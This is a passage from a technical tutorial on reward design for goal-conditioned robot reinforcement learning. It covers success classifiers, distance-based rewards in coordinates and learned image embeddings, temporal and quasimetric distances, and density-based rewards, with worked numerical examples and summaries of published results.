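Robot training in 2026 still uses the simple version, a classifier trained once for each task. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave robots a reward of 1 when such a classifier detected success and 0 otherwise. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, the robots succeeded almost every time at tasks such as assembling parts of a computer and flipping an object in a pan.

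That result is far from the 0% that Singh and colleagues measured for a classifier trained once. The rest of Luo and colleagues' system probably explains much of the difference. They started with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and half of each training batch came from human data. A person also watched the robot and took over when it went wrong. The policy therefore relied less on random search and was less likely to settle on behavior that the classifier wrongly labeled a success.

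*PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) uses a similar setup for insertion and assembly tasks, including work on a data-centre compute tray. The classifier gives a reward only when its output exceeds 0.85. A threshold above 0.5 reduces false positives but misses some real successes.

Newer methods also use the robot's own record of successes and failures. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) rewards states that previously led to success and penalises those that led to failure. The robot therefore gets feedback before an attempt ends, and the paper argues that these rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged. The method still needs a way to judge which attempts succeeded.

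Many recent systems replace the separate classifiers with one pretrained model that judges many tasks from images and an instruction, but the choice of negative examples still matters. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 such reward models, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note that a success detector can reject only the kinds of failed ending that its negatives cover. To reject the wrong object or destination, it needs negatives of that kind or a reliable link between the instruction and the scene.

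## Distance to the goal in coordinates, images and learned features

A designer who has one picture of the finished task, and no failures to compare it with, can still build a reward by measuring how far the current state is from that picture:

r(s′, g) = −‖e(s′) − e(g)‖

The function e turns a state or an image into a list of numbers, and ‖·‖ is usually the straight-line distance between the current list and the goal's list. The numbers can be coordinates, pixel brightnesses or an embedding from a neural network. Yu and colleagues call such measures spatial distances, as opposed to distances in travel time.

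A distance-based reward gives the agent feedback before its first success. But the designer has to assume that each number used to compute the distance matters in proportion to its weight, and that a smaller distance means progress toward the goal.

### How much each coordinate counts

Suppose the goal photograph shows the cup on the plate and the arm at rest, and e lists the positions of the cup and gripper in metres.

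| State | Cup's error | Arm's error | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on the plate, arm still extended | 0 m | 0.6 m | 0.6 |
| Arm at rest, cup beside the plate | 0.2 m | 0 m | 0.2 |

The second state scores better, although the cup is not on the plate. The arm also has to leave its rest position to fetch the cup, so the reward falls at the start of a good attempt.

Multiplying the cup's coordinates by more than 3 reverses the order of these two states, but it does not remove the trade-off. With a weight of 10, a cup 5 cm out of place with the arm at rest is at distance 0.5, which is still closer to the goal than a perfectly placed cup with the arm extended. If the arm's position doesn't matter, its weight should be zero, which is easy to set when the coordinates are named. A goal photograph, however, has to show the arm in some position, and nothing in the image indicates that this position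 is irrelevant.

### A wall between the agent and the goal

An agent stands 1 m from its goal, with a wall in between. The way round takes 10 steps, at an average distance of 3 m from the goal. If the agent stays at the wall forever, it loses 1 on every step. If it takes the detour, it loses about 3 on each of 10 steps and nothing after that:

- Staying: −1/(1 − γ)
- Detour: −3(1 − γ¹⁰)/(1 − γ)

Staying at the wall has the higher return when γ¹⁰ is less than 2/3, which means a discount factor below about 0.96. If the detour takes 20 steps, the threshold rises to 0.98. Without discounting, the rewards along the 10-step detour sum to −30, so staying still has the higher return if episodes last fewer than 30 steps.

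The same distance does no harm as a shaping potential. Let Φ(s) be minus the distance to the goal, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a penalty of 1 for each step until arrival. The bonuses add 1 to the return of either choice, so the detour remains the best policy. With γ = 0.95, the returns are:

| Reward | Stay at the wall | Take the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the distance | −20.0 | −24.1 |
| Step penalty | −20.0 | −8.0 |
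| Step penalty with shaping | −19.0 | −7.0 |

An agent can also get stuck when the policy that maximizes its reward is the one we want. In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) gave agents a reward only at the end of each episode. The reward was 1 if the final state was within a tolerance of the goal and minus the distance to the goal otherwise, so no policy could do better than one that always reached the goal. But in a simulated maze, a standard algorithm trained on this reward learned to enter a corridor that did not lead to the goal, and it never reached the goal in five runs. Hindsight relabelling with a binary reward succeeded in one run of five, because the agent learned little about the far end of the maze from the places it reached by chance.

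Their remedy, Sibling Rivalry, runs two attempts from the same start towards the same goal. Each treats the other's final state as a place to avoid. An attempt that misses the goal g and ends in state s, while the other ends in state x, receives

min(0, d(s, x) − d(s, g))

If both attempts end at the wall, 1 m from the goal, each receives a reward of −1. If one ends at the wall and the other ends 3 m from the goal and 2.5 m from the wall, the second receives −0.5, so it now earns a higher reward than if it had also ended at the wall. The algorithm also leaves the attempt that ended closer to the goal out of the policy update, unless it reached the goal or ended near the other attempt. The agent solved the maze with this method in all five runs.

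### Binary rewards against distance rewards

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested whether distance rewards would help on the robot tasks that their agent had solved with a binary reward and relabelling. If x is the object's position before a step and x′ its position afterwards, the rewards they tried had the form

λ‖g − x‖ᵖ − ‖g − x′‖ᵖ

With λ = 0, the reward is the negative of a power of the distance to the target, and with λ = 1, it is the amount by which that power of the distance fell over the step. The agent did not solve any of the three tasks with any of these rewards, with or without relabelling. Rescaling the distances, capping large ones and rewarding the gripper for approaching the object did not help either.

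Andrychowicz and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the agent maximises something quite different from the success condition, which depends only on whether the object is within a certain radius of the goal at the end. The other is that distance rewards penalise clumsy attempts. In some runs the agent learned not to touch the box.

This second problem is easy to see with the squared distance, which did best among the rewards they tried. Suppose the box is 20 cm from the target and an unskilled push is equally likely to leave it at 10 cm or at 30 cm. Leaving the box alone earns −0.2², or −0.04. Pushing it earns −0.01 or −0.09, an average of −0.05. The agent earns more on average by keeping its gripper away, so it never learns to push accurately. Under the binary reward, a bad push earns the same as doing nothing.

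The experiment replaced the binary reward with the distance, so its results provide little evidence about adding a potential to the binary reward. Even as a replacement, squared distance works in the bit-flipping problem, because every corrected bit brings the row closer to the target and the agent never has to move away from it first.

### From pixels to a compressed image

When the goal is a photograph, the simplest distance compares the two images pixel by pixel. Suppose a white cup covers 100 pixels of an image of a dark table. If the cup does not overlap its position in the goal image, 200 pixels differ whether it is 15 pixels away or 80, so the reward stays the same until the cup begins to overlap its goal position. If an arm that covers 1,000 pixels is out of place, up to 2,000 pixels differ. Each object's weight in the distance therefore depends on its size and contrast in the image.

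Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, measure the distance in a compressed version of the image instead. Their method, RIG, works as follows:

1. Record images while the robot moves at random. They used 10,000 for most simulated tasks.
2. Train a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses each image to a short vector and a decoder reconstructs the image from it.
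3. Draw random vectors from the range the encoder produces, and have the robot practise reaching them as goals.
4. Reward each step with minus the distance between the vectors for the current image and the goal.
5. Relabel recorded steps, partly with goals that the robot later reached and partly with newly drawn vectors.

Step 5 takes little computation because the algorithm can draw a new goal without producing a picture of it. At test time, a person supplies a real photograph and the encoder converts it.

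The encoder also outputs an uncertainty for each number in the vector. Weighting the more certain numbers more heavily gives the distance a probabilistic interpretation, but this worked much worse than equal weights in a simulated pushing task. Nair and colleagues suspect that very small uncertainties made some rewards extremely large. With equal weights, the agent learned faster than with a pixel distance.

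On a physical robot, RIG learned to push a puck to a position shown in an image after about 25,000 recorded steps. Over 15 trials it left the puck 4.5 cm from the target on average, compared with 14.9 cm for hindsight relabelling with pixel distances. The two methods differed in the policy's input as well as the reward, so the simulated test is better evidence about the reward. In simulation with two pucks, RIG outperformed an agent that received the true positions, probably because the reward computed from those positions had local optima.

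However, the autoencoder learns to reproduce images, and it can do that well while encoding little about a small object that determines whether the task succeeded. Its encoding can also become arbitrary when the policy reaches scenes unlike the images it was first trained on. Nair and colleagues therefore keep training the autoencoder on new images, so the reward for the same scene can change during training.

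### Features that follow time in videos

Videos contain information that separate images lack, because the order of the frames shows how a task unfolds. Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, filmed tasks with two cameras and trained a network on sets of three frames. Two frames show the same moment from different angles, and the third comes from another moment in the same video. Training pushes the embeddings to satisfy

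‖f(frame) − f(same moment)‖² + margin < ‖f(frame) − f(other moment)‖²

The matching frames can look much less alike than frames a second apart, so to satisfy the condition in a video of pouring, the network has to ignore the camera angle and detect details such as how much liquid is in the cup. Sermanet and colleagues then rewarded a robot for keeping each of its camera frames close to the corresponding frame of a human demonstration. A physical robot learned to pour this way from a single video of a person, although the network had first trained on other videos of the task.

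A reward that compares each robot frame with the demonstration frame at the same time step also depends on matching the demonstrator's timing. A robot that pours correctly at half the speed loses reward throughout. *XIRL* (2021) instead compares every frame with the average embedding of the last frames of all the demonstrations, so robots with different bodies can take different amounts of time.

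Averaging works if the network gives successful final states similar embeddings. If half of them have an embedding of −1 and the other half +1, the average is 0, and the reward is highest for a state that may not resemble any successful one.

Davchev, Sushkov and colleagues (2021), in *Wish You Were Here*, draw one successful final state as the goal for each attempt, rather than using the average, and add new successes to the collection. To align demonstrations of different lengths, they train the network so that if state B in one demonstration is the closest match for state A in another, A is also the closest match for B. In a simulated cable-insertion task, these features predicted progress through new demonstrations with 79.2% accuracy, compared with 63.6% for a variational autoencoder. The autoencoder was slightly more accurate on the training demonstrations.

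### VIP: one distance for many tasks

All these networks learn from data about the task or the robot. In *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) asked whether one network trained only on videos of people could supply rewards for robot tasks that were not in its training data. Their method, VIP, treats each video clip as a successful attempt to reach its last frame. Each frame before the last gets a reward of −1, so a frame's value is minus the discounted number of frames remaining.

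VIP has no separate value network. It uses minus the embedding distance as the value, and training adjusts the embedding to make that work. One part of the objective pulls the first and last frames of a clip together. The other part works against violations of the Bellman equation between neighbouring frames, which for a frame o followed by o′ requires

d(o, g) = 1 + γ · d(o′, g)

With γ = 0.98, the distances one, two and three frames before the end of a video should be 1, 1.98 and 2.94. The videos do not record the muscle commands that would serve as actions, but Ma and colleagues show that an equivalent form of the learning problem needs no actions if outcomes are deterministic.

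For a robot task, the user supplies a goal image, the network stays fixed, and the reward is the reduction in distance on each step. This can be rewritten as

d(o) − d(o′) = −(1 − γ) · d(o′) + [d(o) − γ · d(o′)]

The bracketed term is a shaping bonus with potential −d, so over an endless task the progress reward has the same optimal policies as the plain distance reward. At γ = 0.95, staying at the wall earns 0 and the detour about −0.2, so an agent rewarded for progress still stays at the wall. It takes the detour only if the far side of the wall is further away in the learned features than the straight-line distance suggests.

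Ma and colleagues tested the VIP reward on 12 simulated kitchen tasks, each filmed from three angles. They used a planner that tries many action sequences and keeps the high-scoring ones. It solved about 30% of the tasks, and 44% when it tried more sequences. With rewards from other pretrained networks, trying more sequences often lowered the success rate, which suggests that the planner was finding states that scored well without advancing the task.

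Reinforcement learning with VIP's reward succeeded in 40% of cases. With a binary reward it solved no tasks, even when the policy received the true state. The binary reward had worked in the hindsight experiments because of relabelling, which was not used here, where each policy had a single goal.

On a physical robot, Ma and colleagues had about 20 demonstrations per task. They trained the policy to imitate the demonstrated actions, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. R3M is an earlier network trained on the same human videos. Each figure is the success rate over 10 trials:

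| Task | VIP, weighted by reward | VIP, equal weights | R3M, weighted by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| Push a bottle | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Place a toy melon | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Fold a towel | 90% | 20% | 0% |

A VIP network trained only on the 20 demonstrations failed every time, so the human videos were essential. This experiment was a less demanding test of the reward than the simulated one, because the robot imitated actions people had chosen instead of searching for states with high scores.

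*Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) takes a similar approach, but gets the features from the robot policy's own image encoder and the goal from the final states of existing demonstrations of the task.

### Turning a distance into a success test

A threshold ε turns an embedding distance into a binary reward, as the tolerance does for positions in the robot-arm tasks. But here ε has no physical unit, so a designer cannot choose it as easily as a tolerance of 5 cm.

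Davchev and colleagues derive the success threshold ε from the demonstrations. They measure the embedding distance between states a few steps apart and set ε to the mean plus some number of standard deviations. If states five steps apart differ by 0.30 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, two standard deviations give a threshold of 0.40. A gap of one step can make the threshold so tight that the test rejects real successes, while a large gap lets in false positives.

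For cable insertion, Davchev and colleagues set the threshold at five steps, which is half a second of the robot's motion. A plug half a second away from being inserted is still outside the socket, so they use the threshold only to reward relabelled goals, and a separate test in the simulator decides whether the plug is in. With hand-built features, their method succeeded in 79% of insertions, compared with 18% for ordinary hindsight relabelling. Learned features did much worse on this task, perhaps because they carried less information about contact.

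A fixed threshold can also become looser during training. *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Venkattaramanujam, Crawford and colleagues, 2019) trained an embedding on the number of steps the agent took between states. As the agent became faster, more states fell within the same threshold. Episodes ended at the edge of this growing region, so the agent never practised the last stretch to the goal. Training the distance on random actions taken after each episode greatly reduced the growth.

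### Inspecting a learned distance

A designer can check such a distance before training a policy. An autoencoder's decoder can turn the goal vector back into a picture. If the puck is missing from that picture, the vector probably contains little information about it, and the reward cannot guide the robot to move it. Venkattaramanujam and colleagues colour each position in a maze by its distance from a chosen state, which shows whether the two sides of a wall count as close.

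Ma and colleagues plot the distance to the last frame over the course of a successful video. Wherever the curve rises, the reward penalises a step that a successful person or robot took. VIP's curves had far fewer of these bumps than the other networks' curves. Some bumps reflect necessary steps. Liang and colleagues point out that a robot pulling back to get a better grip can appear to lose progress when progress is measured by distance.

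A smooth curve on successful videos doesn't show how failures will score. *GORDON* (2026), which measures distances between graphs of the objects in a scene, notes that near the end of a long task several states can be close to the goal and still fail. A designer can look for such states by scoring chosen pairs, such as a plug in its socket and the same plug resting against the rim. If the embedding compares whole images, averaging may nearly erase the difference. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) tries to avoid this by training a small network on detailed image features to measure distances to and between the objects that the goal names. The network learns from states ranked by a known reward, so the method needs a reward that already ranks them correctly.

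## Distance to the goal measured in travel time

An agent on the wrong side of a wall can be 1 m from its goal and still need 10 steps to get there. The number of steps is the *temporal distance*. For environments where every action has a certain outcome, *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) defines it as

d*(s, g) = the length of the shortest sequence of actions that leads from s to g

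with a value of infinity if no such sequence exists.

With a reward of −d*(s′, g), the agent no longer gets trapped at the wall. It receives −10 for every step it stays there, but −9, −8, −7 and so on as it walks around the wall. From any state d steps from the goal, some action leads to a state d − 1 steps away, so the agent never has to give up reward now to earn more later.

The number of steps also depends on the policy. Suppose a cup stands at the edge of a table. The best policy can knock it to the floor in 1 step and needs 25 steps to pick it up and put it back. A robot that is still learning takes an average of 4 steps to knock it down and 40 to put it back. The definition above counts the steps the best policy takes, but a distance learned from recordings often reflects the steps taken by the policy that made them. That distance shrinks as the robot improves, so the same state can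 earn a different reward later in training.

### One step down, 25 steps up

Temporal distance is a *quasimetric*. It is zero from a state to itself, positive between different states, and may differ between the way there and the way back. It also obeys the triangle inequality:

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, y) + d(y, g)

The inequality holds because the agent can always travel from s to y and then on to g, so the shortest trip from s to g cannot take longer than this route.

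A straight-line distance between embeddings is the same in both directions, so it cannot represent that knocking a cup over takes fewer steps than standing it back up. If the network learns a distance of 13 steps for both, the reward penalises a fallen cup about half as much as it should.

The triangle inequality lets a learner combine recordings, which researchers call *stitching*. If one recording shows a robot lifting a cup from the floor to the table in 25 steps, and another shows it moving a cup from the table to a shelf in 10, the distance from the floor to the shelf is at most 35 steps, even if no recording shows the whole trip.

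Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023) prove in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* that the link between quasimetrics and value functions is exact. If every step has a penalty, the lowest expected total penalty for getting from each state to each goal is always a quasimetric, and every quasimetric is the lowest total penalty in some environment. With only a single goal, the value function can have any shape.

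Engineers can build these properties into a network. *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control* (2026) adds a direction-dependent term to an ordinary symmetric distance. A simple example of such a term is max(0, h(g) − h(s)), where h is a learned number for each state. If h is 0 for the floor and 24 for the table, and the symmetric distance between them is 1, the total distance is 25 from the floor to the table and 1 back.

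### Regression on step counts

Hartikainen, Haarnoja and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, learn the distance for the robot's current policy. Their method repeats five steps:

1. Run the policy and record what happens.
2. Pick two states from the same recording, sᵢ at step i and sⱼ at a later step j.
3. Train a network to predict the number of steps between them, by minimising the average of (d(sᵢ, sⱼ) − (j − i))².
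4. Choose a goal from the states that the robot has recently reached.
5. Train the policy with the reward −d(s, g).

Recordings of limited length make long trips look shorter than they are, because a 50-step episode, for example, cannot contain a 60-step trip. Hartikainen and colleagues did not find this to be a major limitation.

In step 4, a person can choose the goal by looking at the final states of several recent episodes and picking the one closest to what they want. To teach a robot to walk forwards, they would pick the state in which the robot got furthest. That state remains the goal until the person chooses again.

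A physical robot hand learned to turn a valve by 180 degrees from camera images in 8 hours, with a person choosing the goal state ten times. Hartikainen and colleagues say that a carefully hand-tuned reward requires roughly as much experience. The person does not need a photograph of the finished task, and the goal always resembles states on which the network has trained. However, the person can only choose states the robot has already reached, so they cannot choose 180 degrees if it has never turned the valve past 170.

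### Commute times

Venkattaramanujam and colleagues, whose success threshold grew looser as their agent got faster, use the *commute time* between two states. This is the average number of steps that a policy takes to get from the first state to the second and back again. Commute time is symmetric, and it is possible to place the states in ordinary space so that the squared distance between any two equals their commute time. They therefore train an embedding e to minimise

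(‖e(s) − e(g)‖² − ½ · (steps there + steps back))²

The learning robot takes 4 steps to knock a cup from the table to the floor and 40 steps to pick it back up, so half the round-trip time, or commute time, is (4 + 40)/2 = 22 steps. An ordinary embedding can represent this number only because averaging removes the difference between the two directions.

The recordings rarely contain both trips equally often, so Venkattaramanujam and colleagues weight each trip by how often the policy visits its starting state. If the robot finds the cup on the floor four times as often as on the table, the distance is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 4 = 32.8 steps.

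*Time-to-Goal* (2026) also learns a symmetric distance, but uses only the order of events. It takes three states from a recording and trains the distance from the first to be smaller for whichever of the other two is nearer in time. A planner can use the learned distance to compare states, but it does not measure the number of steps between them.

### Pushing states apart

The *quasimetric reinforcement learning* of Wang and colleagues aims for the distance of the best policy, even when the recordings come from a poor one. It trains a network that is a quasimetric by construction to

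maximise the average of d(s, g) over randomly chosen states and goals,

subject to d(s, s′) ≤ 1 for every recorded step from s to s′

They compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains. The objects stop moving apart when the shortest chain is tight, so the distance between them equals the length of that chain.

Suppose the recordings contain one route from s to g with 3 steps and another with 5. The cap on each step and the triangle inequality together limit d(s, g) to 3, and the maximisation pushes it up to 3. Regression on the same two trips would give the average, 4. For the cup, the methods compare as follows, if the recordings contain every step of the fastest trips:

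| Method | Table to floor | Floor to table |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on step counts | 4 | 40 |
| Half the commute time, equal weights | 22 | 22 |
| Quasimetric reinforcement learning | 1 | 25 |

Wang and colleagues prove that their objective recovers the shortest distances exactly if the network can represent any quasimetric and the data cover the environment. They also assume that actions have deterministic outcomes. A step that succeeds only by luck still appears in the data and receives the same distance cap as any other step. *Hierarchical Distance Decomposition for Minimum-Action-Distance Estimation* (2026) mentions a newer quasimetric method that learns from data with random outcomes.

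Coverage is also a problem. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) points out that the method applies its caps only to sampled steps, and that the quasimetric structure itself does not encode which paths are blocked.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill, using recordings of random driving. A score of 100 corresponds to a planner with full knowledge of the dynamics:

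| Method | Reaching the hilltop | Reaching nine other states |
|---|---|---|
| Quasimetric reinforcement learning | 95.9 | 85.6 |
| Same objective, symmetric distance | 96.1 | 73.3 |
| Q-learning with relabelling | 89.3 | 22.1 |
| Q-learning with relabelling and a quasimetric network | 96.3 | 85.5 |

An asymmetric distance made no difference for the hilltop goal but helped with the others. Q-learning with a quasimetric network did just as well as the new objective, so on this problem the benefit came from the network's structure rather than the objective.

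The objective mattered more on the Fetch robot-arm tasks, where Q-learning with a quasimetric network was among the worst methods. Wang and colleagues explain that Q-learning has to estimate the values of imperfect policies during training, and these values need not be quasimetrics. Their method learned the pushing task with about a fifth of the experience the strongest competitor needed, and the sliding task with a little over a third.

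### Attempts that never arrive

The regression uses step counts only from completed trips, so the arm's risky route looks a quarter as long as the safe one. It would look just as short even if the swing worked only one time in a hundred.

Akella shows that regression on step counts is equivalent to learning a probability for each arrival time and forcing them to add up to 1. For the swing, this assigns all of the probability to "five steps", however rarely the swing works.

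The resulting distances can also break the triangle inequality. Suppose an agent goes left or right with equal probability. On the left, it reaches the goal on the second step half the time and otherwise gets stuck forever. On the right, it always reaches the goal on the third step. Among the runs that reach the goal, one-third take 2 steps and two-thirds take 3, so the average distance from the start to the goal is 2.67. But the distance from the start to the left-hand state is 1, and so is the distance from that state to the goal. Since 2.67 is more than 1 + 1, the distance is not a quasimetric and cannot be the lowest cost for any set of step costs.

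Hartikainen and colleagues give a similar example of a risky path and therefore advise against choosing the action with the smallest distance to the goal. Their method instead uses the distance as a penalty on every step, so an agent that ends up far from the goal continues to be penalized.

Whether this is enough depends on the distance D that the network assigns to a dropped cup. Consider episodes of 100 steps without discounting. After the first step, the penalties on the safe route are 19, 18, 17 and so on, which add up to 190. The swing costs 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10, plus D on each of the last 95 steps if the cup drops:

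10 + 0.2 × 95 × D = 10 + 19D

The safe route is better only if D is above about 9.5. No recording leads from the gap to the plate, so the network was never trained on a target for that pair of states, and D is whatever the network happens to extrapolate.

Akella's remedy is a classifier with a separate output for each arrival time. The output Cₖ learns to distinguish states in which the agent found itself k steps later from states drawn at random. As with other classifiers, the best possible output depends on a ratio of frequencies:

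Cₖ/(1 − Cₖ) = p(in g after k steps | s, a) / p(g)

The outputs do not have to add up to 1, so the classifier can represent an action that probably never succeeds. If the cup stays where the arm puts it, the probabilities for the two routes are:

| Steps from now | Cup on the plate, risky route | Cup on the plate, safe route |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 to 19 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 20 or more | 0.8 | 1 |

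The policy maximises the discounted sum of these probabilities. This ranks the routes in the same order as the arrival reward, so at γ = 0.99 the arm takes the safe route. An extra training term makes the outputs consistent over time. For example, the probability of being at the goal 10 steps from now should match the average probability of being there 9 steps after the next state.

In simulation, agents trained by regression on step counts learned only the easiest of three robot-arm tasks, moving the gripper to a point, while agents using the arrival-time classifier learned all three. The regression agents chose the action with the smallest estimated distance to the goal, which Hartikainen and colleagues advise against, so the result is not evidence against their full method.

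Akella reports improving on the strongest competing methods by 24% at pushing a block and by 20% at moving one between bins. The consistency term added another 13% on the second task. Part of the gain came from the larger network. Giving an older method the same number of outputs raised its success at pushing by 10%, and training the outputs on separate arrival times added 7%.

### Whether better distances improve control

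Three studies from 2026 give different answers, partly because they use the distance in different places.

In *ChronoSRL*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) train a distance on both arrival times and failed attempts. If an agent does not reach a goal within 1,000 steps, training pushes the learned distance to at least 1,000 steps. In a difficult maze, they started a simulated four-legged robot from every free cell and let it walk to the same goal. Ranking the starting points by learned distance gave much the same order as ranking them by the actual number of steps, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

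Even so, a policy that simply followed this distance did not learn at all. Bohlinger and Peters explain that the distance doesn't measure how reliably the robot arrives or whether it stays. Their policy instead maximises two predictions made from the same embeddings, one about when the robot will arrive and one about how long it will stay near the goal. It reached the goal in more than 97% of episodes in all four mazes, compared with 34% to 92% for other methods. Most of the improvement came from the other parts of the method, while the distance training mainly sped up learning in the hardest mazes. The method failed on robot-arm tasks, where the object rarely moves by chance.

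In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) calculated the exact number of steps from up to 256 landmarks to the goal in simulated mazes, and used these temporal distances to describe the goal to the agent. The exact distances were clearly better than learned ones in two of nine comparisons, clearly worse in one and indistinguishable in six.

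A further test replaced the distances with random numbers that identified the goal's location but carried no geometric information. In a large maze, agents given these numbers succeeded 31.9% of the time, against 30.0% with exact distances and 32.2% with learned ones. When the random numbers were attached to the agent's own position instead, success rose by about 40 percentage points. The agents evidently needed help telling nearby positions apart more than they needed the distance to the goal.

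Sakib and colleagues changed the description of the goal that the networks receive but kept the reward at 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere, so this result does not rule out that a temporal distance could be useful as a reward. The experiments also covered only navigation from coordinates, and the benefit of encoding the agent's position did not carry over to manipulation.

In *From Connectivity to Rewards*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) change the reward using a graph of the states the agent visits, with arrows from earlier states to later ones. An arrow gets more weight if the agent makes the trip often and in few steps. A network learns to predict these weights for new pairs of states, and the agent earns extra reward for states strongly connected to the goal. An optional penalty discourages moves that are easier to make than to undo.

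They added the graph to four existing algorithms. These are the success rates for one of them, averaged over ten runs:

| Simulated task | No graph | Undirected graph | Directed graph | Directed graph and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped maze | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| W-shaped maze | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Walking robot pushes an obstacle | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Course with a drop | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
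| Arm pushes an object | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Accounting for direction helped most where moves are hard to reverse. In the mazes, where the robot can easily turn back, it made little difference or hurt slightly. This is the best evidence of the three that asymmetry matters in a reward, although the graph measures connection strength, not the number of steps. The extra reward is not a shaping potential and can change the optimal policy, so Zhang and colleagues phase it out before training ends. Keeping it at full strength led to worse results.

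### What a designer can test

Unlike most learned rewards, a step count has a physical meaning, so a designer can check whether it is correct. In a simulated maze, a search algorithm can compute the shortest path between any two cells for comparison. On a real robot, every recorded trip gives an upper limit on the shortest distance, so if the robot once got from s to g in 12 steps, a learned shortest distance of 20 is too high.

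The designer can also check the triangle inequality on three states. A violation proves that the numbers are not shortest distances, but passing may prove nothing because, as *NFTR* (2026) notes, a network with the inequality built in satisfies it before any training.

Rank correlation does not measure whether the distances have the right scale. Bohlinger and Peters found that their distances could overestimate the number of steps even though the ranking was good, so a success threshold of "within five steps" would need a separate check.

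Pairs of places that look alike are also worth testing. In *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that senses only its distance to the surrounding walls. Places far apart in the maze could produce similar readings, and all three learned distances they compared tended to confuse such places.

Even accurate step counts can describe the goal poorly. In the goal photograph, the cup is on the plate and the arm is at rest. If the cup is already on the plate but the arm is extended, retracting the arm might take 8 steps. If the cup is still beside the plate, moving it onto the plate and returning the arm to rest might take 30. Temporal distance ranks the finished task above the unfinished one, unlike distance in coordinates. But it still counts the 8 steps needed to retract the arm, and the person may not care where the arm is. If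 any resting place for the arm is acceptable, the designer needs the distance to the nearest state in the goal set, not to the state in the photograph.

Travel time also doesn't measure how the agent travels. Bohlinger and Peters's four-legged robot learned to reach its goal positions by walking backwards. To prevent this, they counted unwanted behaviour as extra time, so that a step with penalty c counts as 1 + λc steps, where λ sets the weight of the penalty. If each step over a laptop counts as 11, a three-step crossing counts as 33, and a robot arm that minimises the total will go around the laptop if that takes at most 32 ordinary steps. The designer then has to check the learned distance against recorded penalties as well as step counts. The penalty can also interfere with the task. When the robot had to climb onto boxes, the penalty for walking backwards kept it from climbing more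 than a few centimetres, so Bohlinger and Peters removed it, and the robot climbs the boxes backwards.

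## Rewards defined by the probability of reaching the goal

The expected number of steps to the goal is infinite if the agent might never reach it. Several methods instead maximize the probability of reaching the goal, which is always finite. These methods also don't require the designer to write a success test or choose a tolerance.

### A reward for an exact state

Suppose the goal is a cup exactly 50 cm along a table, and the arm always leaves it between 45 and 55 cm, with every position equally likely. The chance of the cup ending at exactly 50 cm is zero, because the range contains infinitely many positions. In *C-Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2020) point out that a reward of 1 for matching the goal exactly therefore gives every action a value of zero in a continuous space with some randomness.

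The probability *density* at 50 cm is 0.1 per centimetre. Density is probability per unit of length, and here a total probability of 1 is spread evenly over ten centimetres. A density can exceed 1. If the arm improves until the cup always lands within 2.5 mm of the target, the density there is 2 per centimetre.

Eysenbach and colleagues show that it is unclear what the values learned with hindsight relabelling mean. Relabelling seems to avoid the problem of zero expected returns, because the substitute goal exactly matches a state the agent reached. But the learned values are not expected returns, which are zero, and they are not probability densities, because densities can exceed 1 and these values never do.

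Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use a reward based on the density:

r(s, a, g) = (1 − γ) · p(s′ = g | s, a)

The agent earns more for an action that makes the goal a more likely next state, whether or not it then lands there. Let pₖ(g) be the density at the goal k steps from now. Adding up the discounted rewards gives

Q(s, a, g) = (1 − γ) · [p₁(g) + γp₂(g) + γ²p₃(g) + …]

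The weights 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1, so Q is also a density. If the run had a 1 − γ chance of stopping after each step, Q would be the density of the state in which it stopped. Q is the *discounted density of future states*, written M(g | s, a) below.

Eysenbach and colleagues also count the present state, as step 0, so a state k steps ahead has weight (1 − γ)γᵏ. This multiplies the value of every later visit by γ and does not change which action is best. The examples below count the same way.

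### Passing through or staying

To see which behaviour this objective rewards, divide the table into small cells, so that ordinary probabilities can replace densities. With γ = 0.9:

| Behaviour | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always passes through the goal at step 5 | 0.1 × 0.9⁵ | 0.059 |
| Arrives at step 5 half the time and stays | 0.5 × 0.9⁵ | 0.295 |
| Always arrives at step 5 and stays | 0.9⁵ | 0.590 |

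An agent that reaches the goal at step 5 and stays there collects the weights of step 5 and all later steps, which add up to 0.9⁵. A policy that may reach the goal and stay earns more reward on average than one that is certain to pass through it at the same step, provided the first policy's probability of success exceeds 1 − γ. This threshold is 10% for γ = 0.9 and 1% for γ = 0.99. The reward therefore suits a task where a cup has to remain on a plate, but not one where a robot only has to tap a button once.

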